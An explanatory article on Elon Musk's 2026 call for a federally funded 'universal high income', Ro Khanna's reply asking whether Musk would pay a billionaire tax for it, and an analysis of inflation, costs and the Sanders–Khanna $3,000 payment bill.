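# Ro Khanna's challenge to Elon Musk over a billionaire tax to pay for universal high income

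## What Musk wrote and what Khanna asked

On April 17, 2026, Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX and the richest person in the world, wrote that the US government should respond to unemployment caused by artificial intelligence by sending out checks that amount to a "universal high income". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, replied the same day and asked whether Musk would pay a tax on billionaires to fund the checks. The brief exchange took place on X, the social network Musk owns, and connected a debate about how people will live if machines do much of their work with an older one about how much tax the very rich should pay.

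Musk called "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" the best answer to job losses from AI. He predicted that AI and robots would add far more goods and services than the government added money, and concluded that "there will not be inflation".

Khanna's reply, which the progressive news site Common Dreams printed in full, began "In that case" and asked whether Musk was "willing to pay a modest trillionaire and billionaire tax" to fund "checks to working families". Khanna also asked whether they could "start with the modest $3000 check" that he and Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont had proposed "for families under $150,000".

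Fox Business's *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* reports that Musk posted shortly after midnight on Friday and pinned the post to his profile. Some accounts, including Karl Widerquist's *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, give the date as April 16. Widerquist signed his essay from New Orleans, where it was probably still Thursday night because clocks there run an hour behind the East Coast. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026) gave an early count of 11 million views. The Washington Times (2026) reported more than 32 million views and 126,000 likes within hours. Common Dreams gave neither a time nor a view count for Khanna's reply, so it is unclear how much of Musk's audience saw it.

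Most of the replies that The Washington Times picked out were hostile to the checks themselves. The conservative commentator Justin Haskins warned that the plan would expand federal power over ordinary Americans. Another user feared that a government could withhold payments for political reasons, and a third said that no check replaces the sense of purpose people get from a job. But Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of basic income, wanted the plan "ASAP". Khanna accepted Musk's premise, at least for the sake of argument, and, unlike the others, asked who would pay.

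Both men have a stake in the answer. Musk's companies build the technology whose effects he was describing. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, for factories and homes, and xAI develops large AI models. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders put his fortune at $833 billion in its *Wealth Tax Bill Summary*. At that figure a "trillionaire tax" would have applied to nobody, though by late June Common Dreams was calling Musk the world's first trillionaire.

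Khanna represents a large part of Silicon Valley. The Nation (2026) reported that no other member of Congress has as many billionaire constituents. In an opinion article for Fox News, Khanna wrote that the companies within 50 miles of his district, including Tesla, are worth more than $18 trillion, nearly a third of the US stock market. Some of his own voters would therefore pay a billionaire tax. Supporting the tax may help him elsewhere, since he is a possible candidate for president in 2028.

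### Musk's path from "basic" to "high" income

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no test of income or work. Widerquist, a long-standing advocate, stresses that people keep it however much they earn. A payment of $1,000 a month would raise the lowest income anyone can have from zero to $12,000 a year. Someone with a salary of $50,000 would have $62,000 before tax. The government may tax the salary, but it does not reduce the payment as the salary grows.

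Musk supported this idea, with some resignation, for years before he renamed it. In February 2017 he told a conference of governments in Dubai that "ultimately we are going to have to have a universal basic income", according to the organizers' account, World Government Summit's *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017). He had already said as much to CNBC, according to the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2017). In Dubai, Musk stressed that he was making a prediction, not expressing a wish. He expected robots to do more and more jobs better than people and almost everything to become very cheap, leaving governments no choice. He worried more about how people without work would find meaning. He repeated the forecast in 2018, writing that a universal income would be necessary "if AI takes over most human jobs", and said something similar in 2021 when he announced Tesla's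 robot.

Musk introduced the new name in London on November 2, 2023, in a public conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. "We won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income", he said, as quoted by Taylor (2023) in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*. McGlauflin and Abrams (2023) pointed out at the time, in *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*, that he did not explain the difference. His reason was that everyone would have access to the technology, which sounds more like AI making everybody rich directly than the Treasury mailing checks.

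Musk kept using the phrase "universal high income". In May 2024 he told a Paris technology conference that in a "benign scenario" probably nobody would have a job, but there would be universal high income and no shortage of goods or services (Fortune, 2024). In December 2025 the investor Ray Dalio announced a donation to the "Trump accounts", new government-backed savings accounts for children. Musk replied that the accounts were a nice gesture but that nobody would need to save (Fox Business, *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*).

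Widerquist thinks universal high income is "little more than a rebranding" of basic income. He uses "basic" to mean a base under whatever else a person earns, and that base can be as high as a country can sustain. If "basic" means just enough for basic needs, the two do differ, and Musk seems to use the words this way. But he has never named an amount. Payments of $15,000 and $100,000 a year might both fit his description, but they would be very different commitments for a government.

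For nine years Musk had mostly made forecasts of abundance, which didn't require a budget. In his April 2026 post, he recommended a policy and named the federal government as the payer. International Business Times called the post apparently his most explicit endorsement of federal checks. Because the government would be writing the checks, it is fair to ask where the money would come from.

### Khanna's two questions

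Khanna had discussed the same subject that week, on Tuesday, April 14, in a livestream about AI with Sanders and the author Naomi Klein. The Sanders Institute, which the senator's wife and son helped found, hosted the event, and Khanna and Klein are both fellows there. Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein, Bernie Sanders, and Ro Khanna Roundtable Explores Future of AI* gives the fullest account. Khanna accused technology companies of using AI to eliminate workers and raise profits, and he compared the moment to the Industrial Revolution, when "for 60 years, worker wages fell… even as Britain became wealthy". Many economic historians would say instead that wages barely grew for decades, but his point depends only on the gap between national wealth and ordinary pay. He said the question for AI was whether to "let a few billionaires, trillionaires, call the shots" or to make sure that the technology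 helps workers and raises total productivity.

Sanders said that Musk wanted to build a million robots a year and that the purpose of a robot was "to replace a union worker". Klein came closest to what Musk would write three days later. She said that if people who lost their jobs could count on a guaranteed income, health care and a secure home, "we'd be having a different conversation".

On Tuesday, Khanna talked mainly about who has the power to decide what companies use AI for. His Friday reply was narrower and combined two things that a person could accept or reject separately.

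Khanna gave no rate for the tax in his reply, but he and Sanders had introduced a bill in March that would impose an annual 5% tax on billionaires' net worth. Net worth is the market value of everything a person owns, minus debts. A tax on it is called a wealth tax, and people owe it even in years when they sell nothing and earn nothing.

This differs greatly from how the United States taxes the rich now. Suppose a founder owns shares worth $2 billion in January and $3 billion in December. She has no debts, draws no salary and sells nothing. She owes no income tax on the $1 billion gain, because American law taxes shares only when they change hands, as Fortune (2021) explained in an article on an earlier Democratic plan. A 1% wealth tax on her year-end fortune would cost her $30 million. With no cash coming in, she would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell some shares to pay it.

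The earlier plan, also called a "billionaire tax", would have taken 23.8% of each year's gain in the value of tradable assets, without waiting for a sale. The founder would have owed about $238 million on her $1 billion gain. If her shares then stayed at the same price for a year, she would have owed nothing more under that plan, while the 1% wealth tax would cost her another $30 million.

Musk has been in the founder's position himself. Fortune gave his net worth as $187 billion in May 2024, less than a quarter of what Sanders's office reported in March 2026. He has also argued with Sanders about this before. In 2021 Sanders, with Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats, proposed a yearly tax of 2% on wealth above $50 million and 3% above $1 billion. That November, during a quarrel about taxing the rich, Musk posted, "Want me to sell more stock, Bernie? Just say the word" (Fortune, 2021). The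 post was a taunt, but an owner whose wealth is nearly all in shares may indeed have to sell some of them to pay the tax.

Khanna also asked about the payment. The $3,000 he offered as a start is far from what Musk described. People would get it only once, and only if their household makes $150,000 or less, so it is neither regular nor universal. Khanna's phrase about "families" obscures the fact that the payment is per person. A family of four could receive $12,000, as Fox 13 noted in *New legislation would tax billionaires for $3K payouts to US households*.

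Musk could have said yes to one question and no to the other. He might welcome the checks but want the government to pay for them with borrowed or newly created money, as his remark about the money supply suggests. Or he might accept a tax but prefer to spend the revenue on other things, as the bill would with much of it, including large sums for housing and child care. Khanna tied the two together because the tax pays for the checks in his plan, but nothing in Musk's two sentences committed him to funding them that way.

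Although both men were talking about AI, neither proposal requires recipients to have lost a job to it. The Washington Times described Musk's plan as payments to Americans whom AI had displaced, but he had written "universal". eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* more accurately read him as proposing recurring checks for every citizen. Khanna's payment depends on household income. A warehouse worker with a safe job and a household income of $50,000 would get $3,000, while a programmer who has just lost her job to an AI system would get nothing if her household still made $160,000.

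There is a practical case for paying people whether or not they have lost a job. Otherwise somebody would have to prove that AI caused each layoff, and employers rarely have a single reason for layoffs. Khanna conceded this in June, when he told the economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *Catching Up With Ro Khanna*, that technology executives tell him they hired too many people during the pandemic and are now correcting for it. The drawback is that much of the money goes to people who have lost nothing, while someone who has lost a whole career gets no more than they do.

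### Whether Musk replied

The coverage includes no answer from Musk to either question. Common Dreams reported none, and neither did Semafor's *Progressives skeptical of tech billionaires’ UBI support* (2026), which quoted his post a week later and gathered House Democrats' doubts about it. Little can be concluded from this, because a post with tens of millions of views draws more replies than anyone can read, and Musk may never have seen Khanna's.

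A month before the exchange, Musk had argued that taxing billionaires would barely reduce the national debt. Fortune (2026) checked the arithmetic and found it sound, since the $8.2 trillion owned by the country's 938 billionaires would cover only about a fifth of the debt. But it also pointed out that Sanders and Khanna were proposing a 5% annual tax to pay for new spending rather than to pay down the debt. Musk had not said whether he would pay such a tax to fund the checks he wanted.

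In June, Musk called Khanna "such an evil liar". 2paragraphs attributed the attack to a trillionaire tax in its headline, *Elon Musk Slams Congressman Over Trillionaire Tax* (2026). But Khanna told Krugman that month that the quarrel began with his own comments about the deaths that Musk's cuts to foreign aid might cause.

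## Universal high income and the claim that it causes no inflation

Musk has never published a budget for universal high income, but in the spring and summer of 2026 he explained several times why he thinks the government would not have to find the money. On June 20, during a discussion on X about government oversight of AI, he wrote, "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury". *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026) reported that Musk also predicted deflation, a general fall in prices, and gave no funding mechanism or timeline.

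In July Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked Musk whether supporting people who lose their jobs would require much higher taxes on capital. He answered that the Treasury should "just simply issue people checks". She objected that checks with no revenue behind them cause inflation. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he replied that inflation is "simply the ratio of money to goods and services" and that the government could create the money "in the database", as long as output grew faster.

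His argument runs as follows:

1. AI and robots will greatly increase the output of goods and services.
2. Output will grow faster than the money supply, even counting the money the government creates for the checks.
3. Prices rise only if the money supply grows faster than output.
4. Therefore the checks will not cause inflation.

If the checks cause no inflation, they also need no tax, though Musk did not say so in April. The US government pays its bills in dollars, which the country can create, so it cannot run out of them as a household can. A tax still matters to such a government because it takes spending power from some people, which lets others spend more without pushing up prices. If prices are not going to rise anyway, the tax is not needed for that purpose. When Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he should pay more to fund transfer programs, he said that he already paid a lot and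 that taxation would become "somewhat irrelevant".

Musk has also admitted that the plan has gaps. When Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who chairs the XPrize Foundation, asked him how universal high income might work, Musk said, "This is my intuition but I don't know how to do it", according to Metatrends' *A Plan for UHI (Universal High Income)*.

### The equation behind the argument

Economists describe the link between money and prices with the equation of exchange:

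MV = PY

M is the money supply. V is velocity, the number of times a year that the average dollar is spent on newly produced goods and services. P is the price level, and Y is real output, meaning output adjusted for price changes. Both sides measure total spending, so the equation is true by definition. Economists disagree about which of the other terms change when M does.

Imagine an island where bread is the only product and $100 in coins changes hands five times a year, so the islanders spend $500 a year. If the bakery makes 250 loaves, a loaf costs $2. If robots then double the output to 500 loaves and the same coins keep moving at the same pace, the price falls to $1. But if the government also mints another $100 and hands it out, people spend $1,000 on 500 loaves and the price stays at $2. Musk expects the same thing to happen in the United States, and his reasoning holds under the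 island's assumptions.

For small changes, the equation becomes a sum of growth rates:

growth of money + growth of velocity ≈ inflation + growth of real output

For large changes, the exact version is (1 + m)(1 + v) = (1 + π)(1 + y), where m, v, π and y are the growth rates of money, velocity, prices and output. If velocity and prices both stay the same, either version reduces to m = y, so output must grow exactly as fast as money. Musk's "ratio of money to goods and services" is M divided by Y, which follows the price level only if velocity doesn't change.

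Recent American figures fit the equation well. M2, the usual broad measure of money, counts cash, checking and savings deposits, small time deposits and retail money market funds. According to the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures*, M2 was $23.53 trillion in October 2026, 5.9% more than a year earlier. *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026) put the rise in consumer prices at 3.4%. *Elon Musk says AI is the only way* (Pringle, 2026) cited a forecast by the bank BNP Paribas of 2.6% economic growth for the year. Inflation and growth add up to 6.0%, so velocity has probably changed little, although the periods don't match exactly and the close fit is partly luck. Money is already growing faster than output, even though the government has not yet created any to fund the checks.

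### How fast output would have to grow

Musk has not named an amount, so others have supplied their own. Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute told Semafor that $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year, or half the federal budget. His figure implies about 308 million recipients, but paying everyone would cost more than $4 trillion.

Suppose the government covers Bourne's $3.7 trillion entirely by money financing, which means paying with newly created money instead of taxes or borrowing. The Treasury cannot create dollars by itself. It would sell bonds, the Federal Reserve would buy them from investors with new money, and the checks would arrive in people's bank accounts, where they count as part of M2. In the first year M2 would grow by

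3.7 ÷ 23.53 = 15.7%

If velocity stayed steady and nothing else added to the money supply, real output would have to grow by 15.7% that year to keep prices level. But banks normally create money when they lend. If M2 also kept growing by 5.9% from other sources, output would have to grow by 21.6%.

Diamandis thinks $1,000 a month is too little to replace a lost salary. In Metatrends' *From UBI to UHI (In 3 Steps)*, he proposes $3,000, which he says is the cost of a plain but stable life in median America. Paying that to 250 million adults would cost about $9 trillion a year, more than the entire federal budget. He calls this "the wrong number" because he would pay only the 50 to 80 million people who could not get through the transition without help, so the payment would no longer be universal. He would also fund it without new money, by having companies that replace workers with AI and robots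 pay into a national fund.

| Monthly payment | Cost per year | Output growth needed in year one, if the checks are the only new money | Output growth needed if M2 also grows 5.9% from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to every American (Bourne's figure) | $3.7 trillion | 15.7% | 21.6% |
| $3,000 to 250 million adults | $9 trillion | 38.2% | 44.1% |
| $3,000 to 50–80 million people | $1.8–2.9 trillion | 7.6–12.2% | 13.5–18.1% |

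American output last grew by more than 15% a year during the mobilization of 1941 to 1943. Economists expect far less from AI. The median forecast among surveyed economists is that labor productivity, or output per hour worked, will grow 2.5% a year (Fortune, 2026). If AI also puts people out of work, total hours fall and output grows more slowly than that. At 2.5% output growth, the government could create about $590 billion in new money a year without raising prices, enough for roughly $160 a month per person. This would require the Federal Reserve to stop all other growth in the money supply, for example by raising interest rates until people borrowed less.

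The required growth falls over time, because each year's $3.7 trillion adds to a larger stock of money. It would be 13.6% in the second year and 12.0% in the third. After ten years of such checks, M2 would reach $60.5 trillion, and output would have to be 2.6 times today's level, which means average growth of 9.9% a year. China came close to that pace for about three decades, but it started out very poor.

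Musk has much faster growth in mind. He told Minton Beddoes to consider output rising by "a thousand percent" when they were discussing the world of 2036. Elevenfold growth over ten years, at a steady rate, would be 27% a year. Bourne's checks would not then push inflation above the Federal Reserve's usual 2% target. To meet that target, the Fed would have to add about $7 trillion to the money supply in the first year alone, nearly twice what the checks cost. Even the $9 trillion version would raise prices by only about 9% in the first year and hardly at all in the second. Prices would then fall, and by the end of the ten years they would be 56% lower than today.

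In such an economy, someone would have to create vast amounts of money to stop prices from collapsing. Musk made this point when he wrote that "you must issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation", as quoted in Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*. Falling prices hurt anyone with debts, because a mortgage stays the same while wages and house prices may fall. Central banks usually create money by buying bonds. Sending it to households instead is an old idea, which Milton Friedman illustrated in 1969 by imagining a helicopter that drops cash.

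So the result depends mostly on how fast output grows. Musk's argument works at 27% a year and fails badly at 2.5%. He can fairly say that past growth is a poor guide, because economies have always needed people to do the work and the number of people grows slowly, whereas robots could build more robots.

### Velocity, timing and land

The calculations so far are based on steady velocity, but velocity can change a great deal. In 2020 M2 grew by about a quarter while the government sent out pandemic checks. Prices barely moved at first, because shops were closed and households saved much of the money. By June 2022, after people had started spending again, consumer prices were rising by about 9% a year. The checks were only part of the cause, along with shortages and expensive energy. But because of the delay, a government could see a year of stable prices and wrongly conclude that its checks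 don't cause inflation.

Universal high income could push velocity either way. People with little money tend to spend a check quickly. If velocity rose by 5%, Bourne's checks would require 21.5% growth instead of 15.7%. People who expect prices to fall, however, have a reason to delay purchases, which lowers velocity and allows more new money without inflation. Unemployment would also limit the added spending, because a worker whose check merely replaces lost wages spends about what she spent before. But universal checks also go to everyone who still has a salary, and what those people spend from their checks is extra.

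Timing is a bigger difficulty for Musk. People can spend a check within days, but factories and robots take years to build. If the government began paying $1,000 a month in new money while output grew by 2.5%, the equation implies that prices would rise by about 13% in the first year. At $3,000 a month for every adult, it implies a rise of about 35%.

Diamandis, who shares Musk's optimism, describes the years from about 2026 to 2031 as a "valley" in which many people have lost their jobs but most things still cost what they used to. He says a family on $3,000 a month in 2028 would live in a world that is "still largely expensive". Musk also expects "a bumpy road" and concedes that people will need money until abundance arrives. According to Neowin's *Elon Musk explains how AI and robotics can solve the massive US*, he predicted in late 2025 that output would outpace inflation within three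 years or less, which means by late 2028.

AI may also take jobs without adding much output at first. Suppose a company replaces 100 call center workers with software that answers the same number of calls. Its costs fall and its profits rise, but its output stays the same. The country gains output only when the workers find other work, or when the company and its customers use the savings to produce something new. Until then, the 100 workers need checks, but there are no additional goods for them to buy.

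The government could start with small checks and raise them only as fast as stable prices allow. That should prevent most of the inflation, but it would also mean smaller checks whenever growth slowed, which is when many people would need them most.

Some things would stay scarce however many robots there were. P is an average, so it can fall while the price of one important item rises. If 120 families want the 100 apartments near a good school and each family gets another $1,000 a month, they will probably bid up the rent, and much of the money will then go to the landlords. The same applies to beachfront land or anything else people value partly because others cannot have it.

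Diamandis replies that robots will make building cheaper and that remote services will let people live in less expensive places. He expects a $350,000 home to cost $110,000, but his figures for labor savings explain only part of that drop. He says labor makes up 40 to 50% of building costs and that robots could cut labor costs by 50 to 70%. That would lower the total by 20 to 35%, so the house would still cost at least $227,500. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper materials or land. He also warns that companies may not pass lower costs on to customers, and gives mobile data as an example.

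Musk himself told Minton Beddoes that electricity, cooling and chips are now holding back the growth of AI. He hopes to get around the power shortage by putting data centers in space, after which he expects chips to become the main constraint again. These limits make a sudden jump to what he calls a "quasi-infinite economy" harder to believe, though they don't rule out rapid growth.

### Objections about work, taxes and debt

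Many of Musk's critics object more to his prediction of mass unemployment than to his view of prices. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former principal economic adviser to India's finance ministry, wrote that AI would cause "dislocation" but create new jobs "in the medium term", according to eWeek. He added that universal high income "will bankrupt any government that attempts it". Bankruptcy is a serious danger if the government borrows the money, but Musk wants to create it. A country that creates money in its own currency will run into inflation before it runs out of funds, so Sanyal's objection doesn't quite address Musk's proposal.

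*Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, says Musk is "almost certainly right" about AI pushing prices down, but argues that generous checks would lead people to work less just when they need to find new kinds of jobs. It cites translation, where AI lowered prices and people bought more, while some translators specialized and others left the field. Bourne likewise expects people to move into jobs where they keep a comparative advantage, meaning they give up less by doing the work than a machine would.

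If Reason is right that the checks would discourage work, they would reduce output (Y) while increasing the money supply (M), which would weaken the argument that they cause no inflation. This matters most in the early years, when the economy still depends on human labor. In the world Musk expects, people who stopped working would barely reduce output.

Even Widerquist, who supports basic income, calls Musk's prediction about inflation "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". He thinks it could come true but doubts that a country can depend on it "year-after-year-after-year". He argues that the government will at some point have to discourage wealthier people from spending to make room for what everyone else buys, and that a well-aimed tax is the best way to do it.

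His work also helps explain why cost estimates differ so much. Widerquist and the economist Jack Rossbach calculated that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67% of GDP, down from more than 9% half a century ago. This is a net cost, which leaves out money that recipients pay back in tax. Someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax adds nothing to it. Bourne's much larger figure counts every dollar the government sends out. Without taxes, the government recovers none of the money and has to create the full amount, so Musk cannot use the low net cost to defend untaxed checks.

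Musk makes a similar claim about the national debt. Pringle quotes him as saying that AI and robotics are "pretty much the only thing" that will solve the problem, and compares this with a Brookings Institution study. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) modeled the federal budget through 2036 and found that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. But AI could also increase pension spending by lengthening lives, push people out of work, raise interest rates, start an arms race and shift income from wages to more lightly taxed profits. Together these effects could cancel more than half of the improvement.

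Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, estimates that a $2.2 trillion gain would shrink to $1 trillion a year or less. Bourne's checks would cost almost four times that. Harris and colleagues also found that GDP growth affects the deficit far more than anything else in their model, so Musk could answer that they assumed too little growth.

The shift from wages to profits matters most for Khanna's question. Individual income taxes bring in 52% of federal revenue and corporate taxes about 6%, according to Bove. If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, the economy can grow quickly while tax revenue lags behind. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), the debt levels off relative to the economy in the most optimistic scenario of a Yale Budget Lab model, which combines strong productivity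 growth with no mass unemployment. Musk instead expects strong growth with mass unemployment, and he also wants generous checks.

### If Musk is right, and if he is wrong

If output grows as fast as Musk expects, the government does not need Khanna's tax to keep the checks from causing inflation. But the checks would buy only a small share of that output. US output is now a little over $30 trillion a year. If it grew elevenfold while every adult received $3,000 a month in new money, the checks would buy about 6% of it by the tenth year. If AI and robots did most of the work, most of the rest would go to whoever owned them, and creating dollars would not change who owns the companies. So a person could agree with Musk about inflation and still want to tax billionaires or give the public shares in AI companies.

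Creating money to pay for checks also deprives people of purchasing power they would otherwise gain, though less visibly than a tax. If output doubles and the money supply stays the same, a saver with $10,000 can buy twice as much as before. If the government doubles the money supply to pay for the checks, prices stay level and she loses that gain. Daniel Schreiber, who runs the insurance company Lemonade, would make a similar transfer openly. His plan, which Diamandis has promoted, would raise a value-added tax just enough to cancel the price cuts that AI makes possible, and use the revenue for payments.

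New money can fund the checks indefinitely only if output keeps growing. Once growth stops, every further check adds money without adding goods. After an elevenfold boom in output, prices could take years to climb back to where they started, but they eventually would. A tax could keep paying for the checks in a rich economy that had stopped growing.

If Musk is wrong about growth, or right but ten years early, the government would have to fund the checks through taxes, borrowing or spending cuts. Fortune (2026) reported in August that investors were demanding more than 5.3% on 30-year government bonds. At that rate, borrowing to fund one year of Bourne's checks would add almost $200 billion to annual interest costs, and each further year would add about as much again. Funding them through cuts would mean removing more than half of a $7 trillion budget. Musk tried to cut spending in 2025 through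 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), but auditors could not verify its claimed savings for 96% of the grants they examined, according to Barrington. In October 2026 he said DOGE had shown that government cannot cut the deficit, according to *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt* (Stan, 2026).

Because nobody knows yet which of these futures is coming, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, see particular value in policies that work across different scenarios. Tax-funded checks meet that standard better than unfunded ones, because Congress can repeal a tax it turns out not to need, while prices that have already risen seldom come back down. But a tax heavy enough to slow investment in AI and robots would delay the abundance that was supposed to make the checks affordable.

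## The $3,000 payment

The $3,000 payment that Khanna proposed to Musk as a start would go to each adult and child in households with incomes of $150,000 or less, according to *The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act*, a summary of the Sanders–Khanna bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. A qualifying couple with two children would get $12,000. The payment would come once, in the bill's first year, according to the office's press release, *Sanders and Khanna Introduce Legislation to Tax Billionaire Wealth*.

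### Who would get it

The bill would rewrite the part of the tax code that authorized the third round of pandemic checks in 2021, according to CongressDocket's section-by-section digest. It would not create a new agency to pay people. The 2021 checks were a refundable tax credit, so people received the money even if they owed no tax. The IRS sent most of it out in advance, using tax returns it already had, and anyone who got too little could claim the rest on their next return. The bill would raise the amount from $1,400 to $3,000 and move the dates forward by five years.

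The old law does not quite match the sponsors' promise. In the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code*, the income limits apply to each tax return, not to each household. A single person gets the full amount up to $75,000, a single parent filing as "head of household" up to $112,500, and a married couple filing together up to $150,000. Above those limits the payment shrinks, reaching zero at $80,000, $120,000 and $160,000. CongressDocket lists no change to these limits. (It does mention higher "phaseout thresholds", but the subsection it cites is about missing Social Security numbers, not income.)

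If the limits stay as they are, a woman who lives alone and makes $100,000 would get nothing, although her household income is well under $150,000. Three roommates making $70,000 each would all get $3,000, although their household income is $210,000. The test also ignores wealth. A founder with $3 billion in shares and no income would qualify for the $3,000 while owing at least $100 million in billionaire tax.

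The payment shrinks quickly above the limits. A family of four would get $12,000 at an income of $150,000 and nothing at $160,000, so each extra dollar of income in that range would reduce its payment by $1.20. The family making $160,000 would end up with $2,000 less than the one making $150,000, even before tax. This does little harm in a one-time payment, because people have already earned most of the income that counts. If Congress made the payment annual and kept the same rule, some people would have good reason to turn down overtime.

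The rules could incidentally help some people who lose their jobs to AI. The IRS would base the advance payment on income in 2024, or in 2025 if the person had already filed that year's return, but the credit depends on income in 2026. A single programmer who made $140,000 in both 2024 and 2025 and lost her job in January 2026 would get no advance payment. If she earned less than $75,000 in 2026, she could claim the full $3,000 on the return she files in early 2027. Someone who received the advance but whose 2026 income rose above the limit would not have to repay it.

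### What it would cost

The sponsors put the cost at $959 billion, enough to pay $3,000 each to about 320 million people, or roughly 94% of the US population. But *Taxing all 938 billionaires at 100%* (Gioino, 2026) puts the eligible share at "roughly 74% of the nation". Paying that share, about 253 million people, would cost about $760 billion.

Neither Gioino nor Sen. Bernie Sanders's office shows the calculations behind these figures, so the $200 billion difference has no clear explanation. Part of it may come from counting households instead of tax returns. A 23-year-old who lives with well-paid parents but files her own return can qualify even though her household makes far more than $150,000. In 2021 the government paid out roughly $400 billion under the same income limits, enough for about 286 million full payments of $1,400. The same number of $3,000 payments would cost about $860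 billion. Incomes have risen since then but the limits have not, so the true cost may be even lower. The sponsors' figure looks too high unless they intend looser limits than those in current law.

### The gap in the first year

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated for the sponsors that the billionaire tax would raise $368.5 billion a year at first and about $4.4 trillion over ten years (Saez and Zucman, 2026). Some tax analysts consider the ten-year figure far too high, according to Bloomberg Government's *Progressives Float Annual Wealth Tax on Billionaires* (2026). Even if it is right, the payment would use up 2.6 years of revenue at the initial annual amount. In the first year, the government would be $590.5 billion short, with nothing left for the rest of the bill.

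Angelo (2026) writes in *Bernie Sanders' billionaire tax would soak about 900 people* that the first year's revenue would pay for the checks and later revenue would pay for the other programs, but this is impossible on the sponsors' own figures.

The timing makes the gap wider. The IRS would have to send all advance payments by December 31, 2026. The billionaire tax depends on what a person owns on the last day of the year, and it is due along with the income tax return, according to WeVote Project's *Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act*. So the first tax money would arrive in the spring of 2027 at the earliest, after the advance payments had gone out. (Congress has not passed the bill, so any later version would need new dates.)

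CongressDocket's digest lists nothing to cover the gap, such as a reserve fund or a rule that the payments must wait for the revenue. The only earmark it lists is 1% of the tax for IRS enforcement. The Treasury pays refundable credits out of its general funds, like other tax refunds. Khanna offered Musk a check paid for by billionaires, but because the government already runs a large deficit, it would at first have to borrow the money by selling bonds.

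The payment could also push up prices. It would give people more than twice as much money as the 2021 checks did, or about 3% of a year's US output. The billionaire tax would do little to offset this, because billionaires spend only a small part of their wealth. Someone who owes $1 billion will probably sell shares and live as before. The effect on prices would depend on how much of the money households saved or used to pay off debts.

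### The rest of the spending list

The payment is the second-largest item in the sponsors' summary. The largest would reverse cuts that President Trump's 2025 budget law made to Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and to insurance subsidies under the Affordable Care Act.

| Use of the money | Stated cost |
|---|---|
| Reverse the cuts to Medicaid and the Affordable Care Act | $1,100 billion |
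| Pay $3,000 per person, once | $959 billion |
| Build, repair or preserve over 7 million affordable homes | $856 billion |
| Limit child care costs to 7% of a family's income | $700 billion |
| Expand home health care under Medicaid | $300 billion |
| Add dental, vision and hearing care to Medicare, the health program for older people | $290 billion |
| Set a minimum salary of $60,000 for public school teachers | $152 billion |
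| **Total** | **$4,357 billion** |

Subtracting this total from $4.4 trillion leaves $43 billion. That would pay for a second check of about $135 for each of the same 320 million people. The remainder and the size of the second check are uncertain because the $4.4 trillion is rounded.

The list also leaves out interest. The government would probably need most of the decade to pay back what it had borrowed for the checks, because the other programs would cost an average of $340 billion a year, close to what the tax would raise at first. Most of the new Medicare benefits would wait until 2028, which would free some money for repayment in the early years, but other programs would start sooner. PRIA's *Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act* gives October 1, 2026 as the start of the child care program, and CongressDocket lists $85.6 billion a year for housing from fiscal year 2026. If the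 government repaid the $959 billion in equal steps over ten years at 5% interest, the interest would come to about $240 billion, more than five times what is left over.

Congress could drop the other programs and spend all the tax revenue on checks. Over ten years, $4.4 trillion would give each of the 320 million people about $115 a month. A payment of $1,000 a month to every American would cost about ten times what the tax would raise in its first year.

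### Earlier checks

The United States has sent out payments like this before. The first pandemic check, in 2020, was $1,200 per adult and $500 per child, according to the U.S. Code. The second was $600 per person, according to *FAQs Tariff Refunds for Working Families Act* from Sen. Heinrich's office, and the third was $1,400. A couple with two young children who qualified in full each time received $11,400 in total. The bill would give them slightly more in one year. The only dependents the first two laws counted were children, while the third, like the bill, counted all dependents, including college students and elderly parents whom the taxpayer supports.

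Musk once entertained a one-time check. In February 2025, when Musk was leading DOGE, the investor James Fishback suggested giving households a fifth of its savings as a "DOGE dividend". Musk replied that he "will check with the President" (Morris, 2025, *Elon Musk mulls giving Americans a $5,000 check based on DOGE savings*). Fishback arrived at $5,000 per household by assuming that DOGE would save $2 trillion. A fifth of that is $400 billion, enough to pay 80 million of the country's more than 130 million households.

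DOGE was claiming $55 billion in savings at the time, and reporters had already found errors in that figure. A fifth of it would have given the same 80 million households about $138 each. The government never sent the checks.

Fishback's plan would have paid a person living alone more than Khanna's, but a family of four would get more than twice as much under Khanna's. Musk was evidently willing to consider a one-time check well short of a "high income". But the money for it was to come from spending cuts, and by 2026 he was talking about newly created money, neither of which would have cost him anything in tax.

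### How far it is a first step

| | The $3,000 payment | Universal high income |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $3,000 per person | Well above basic needs; Musk has given no figure |
| Frequency | Once | Regular |
| Who qualifies | People below an income limit | Everyone |
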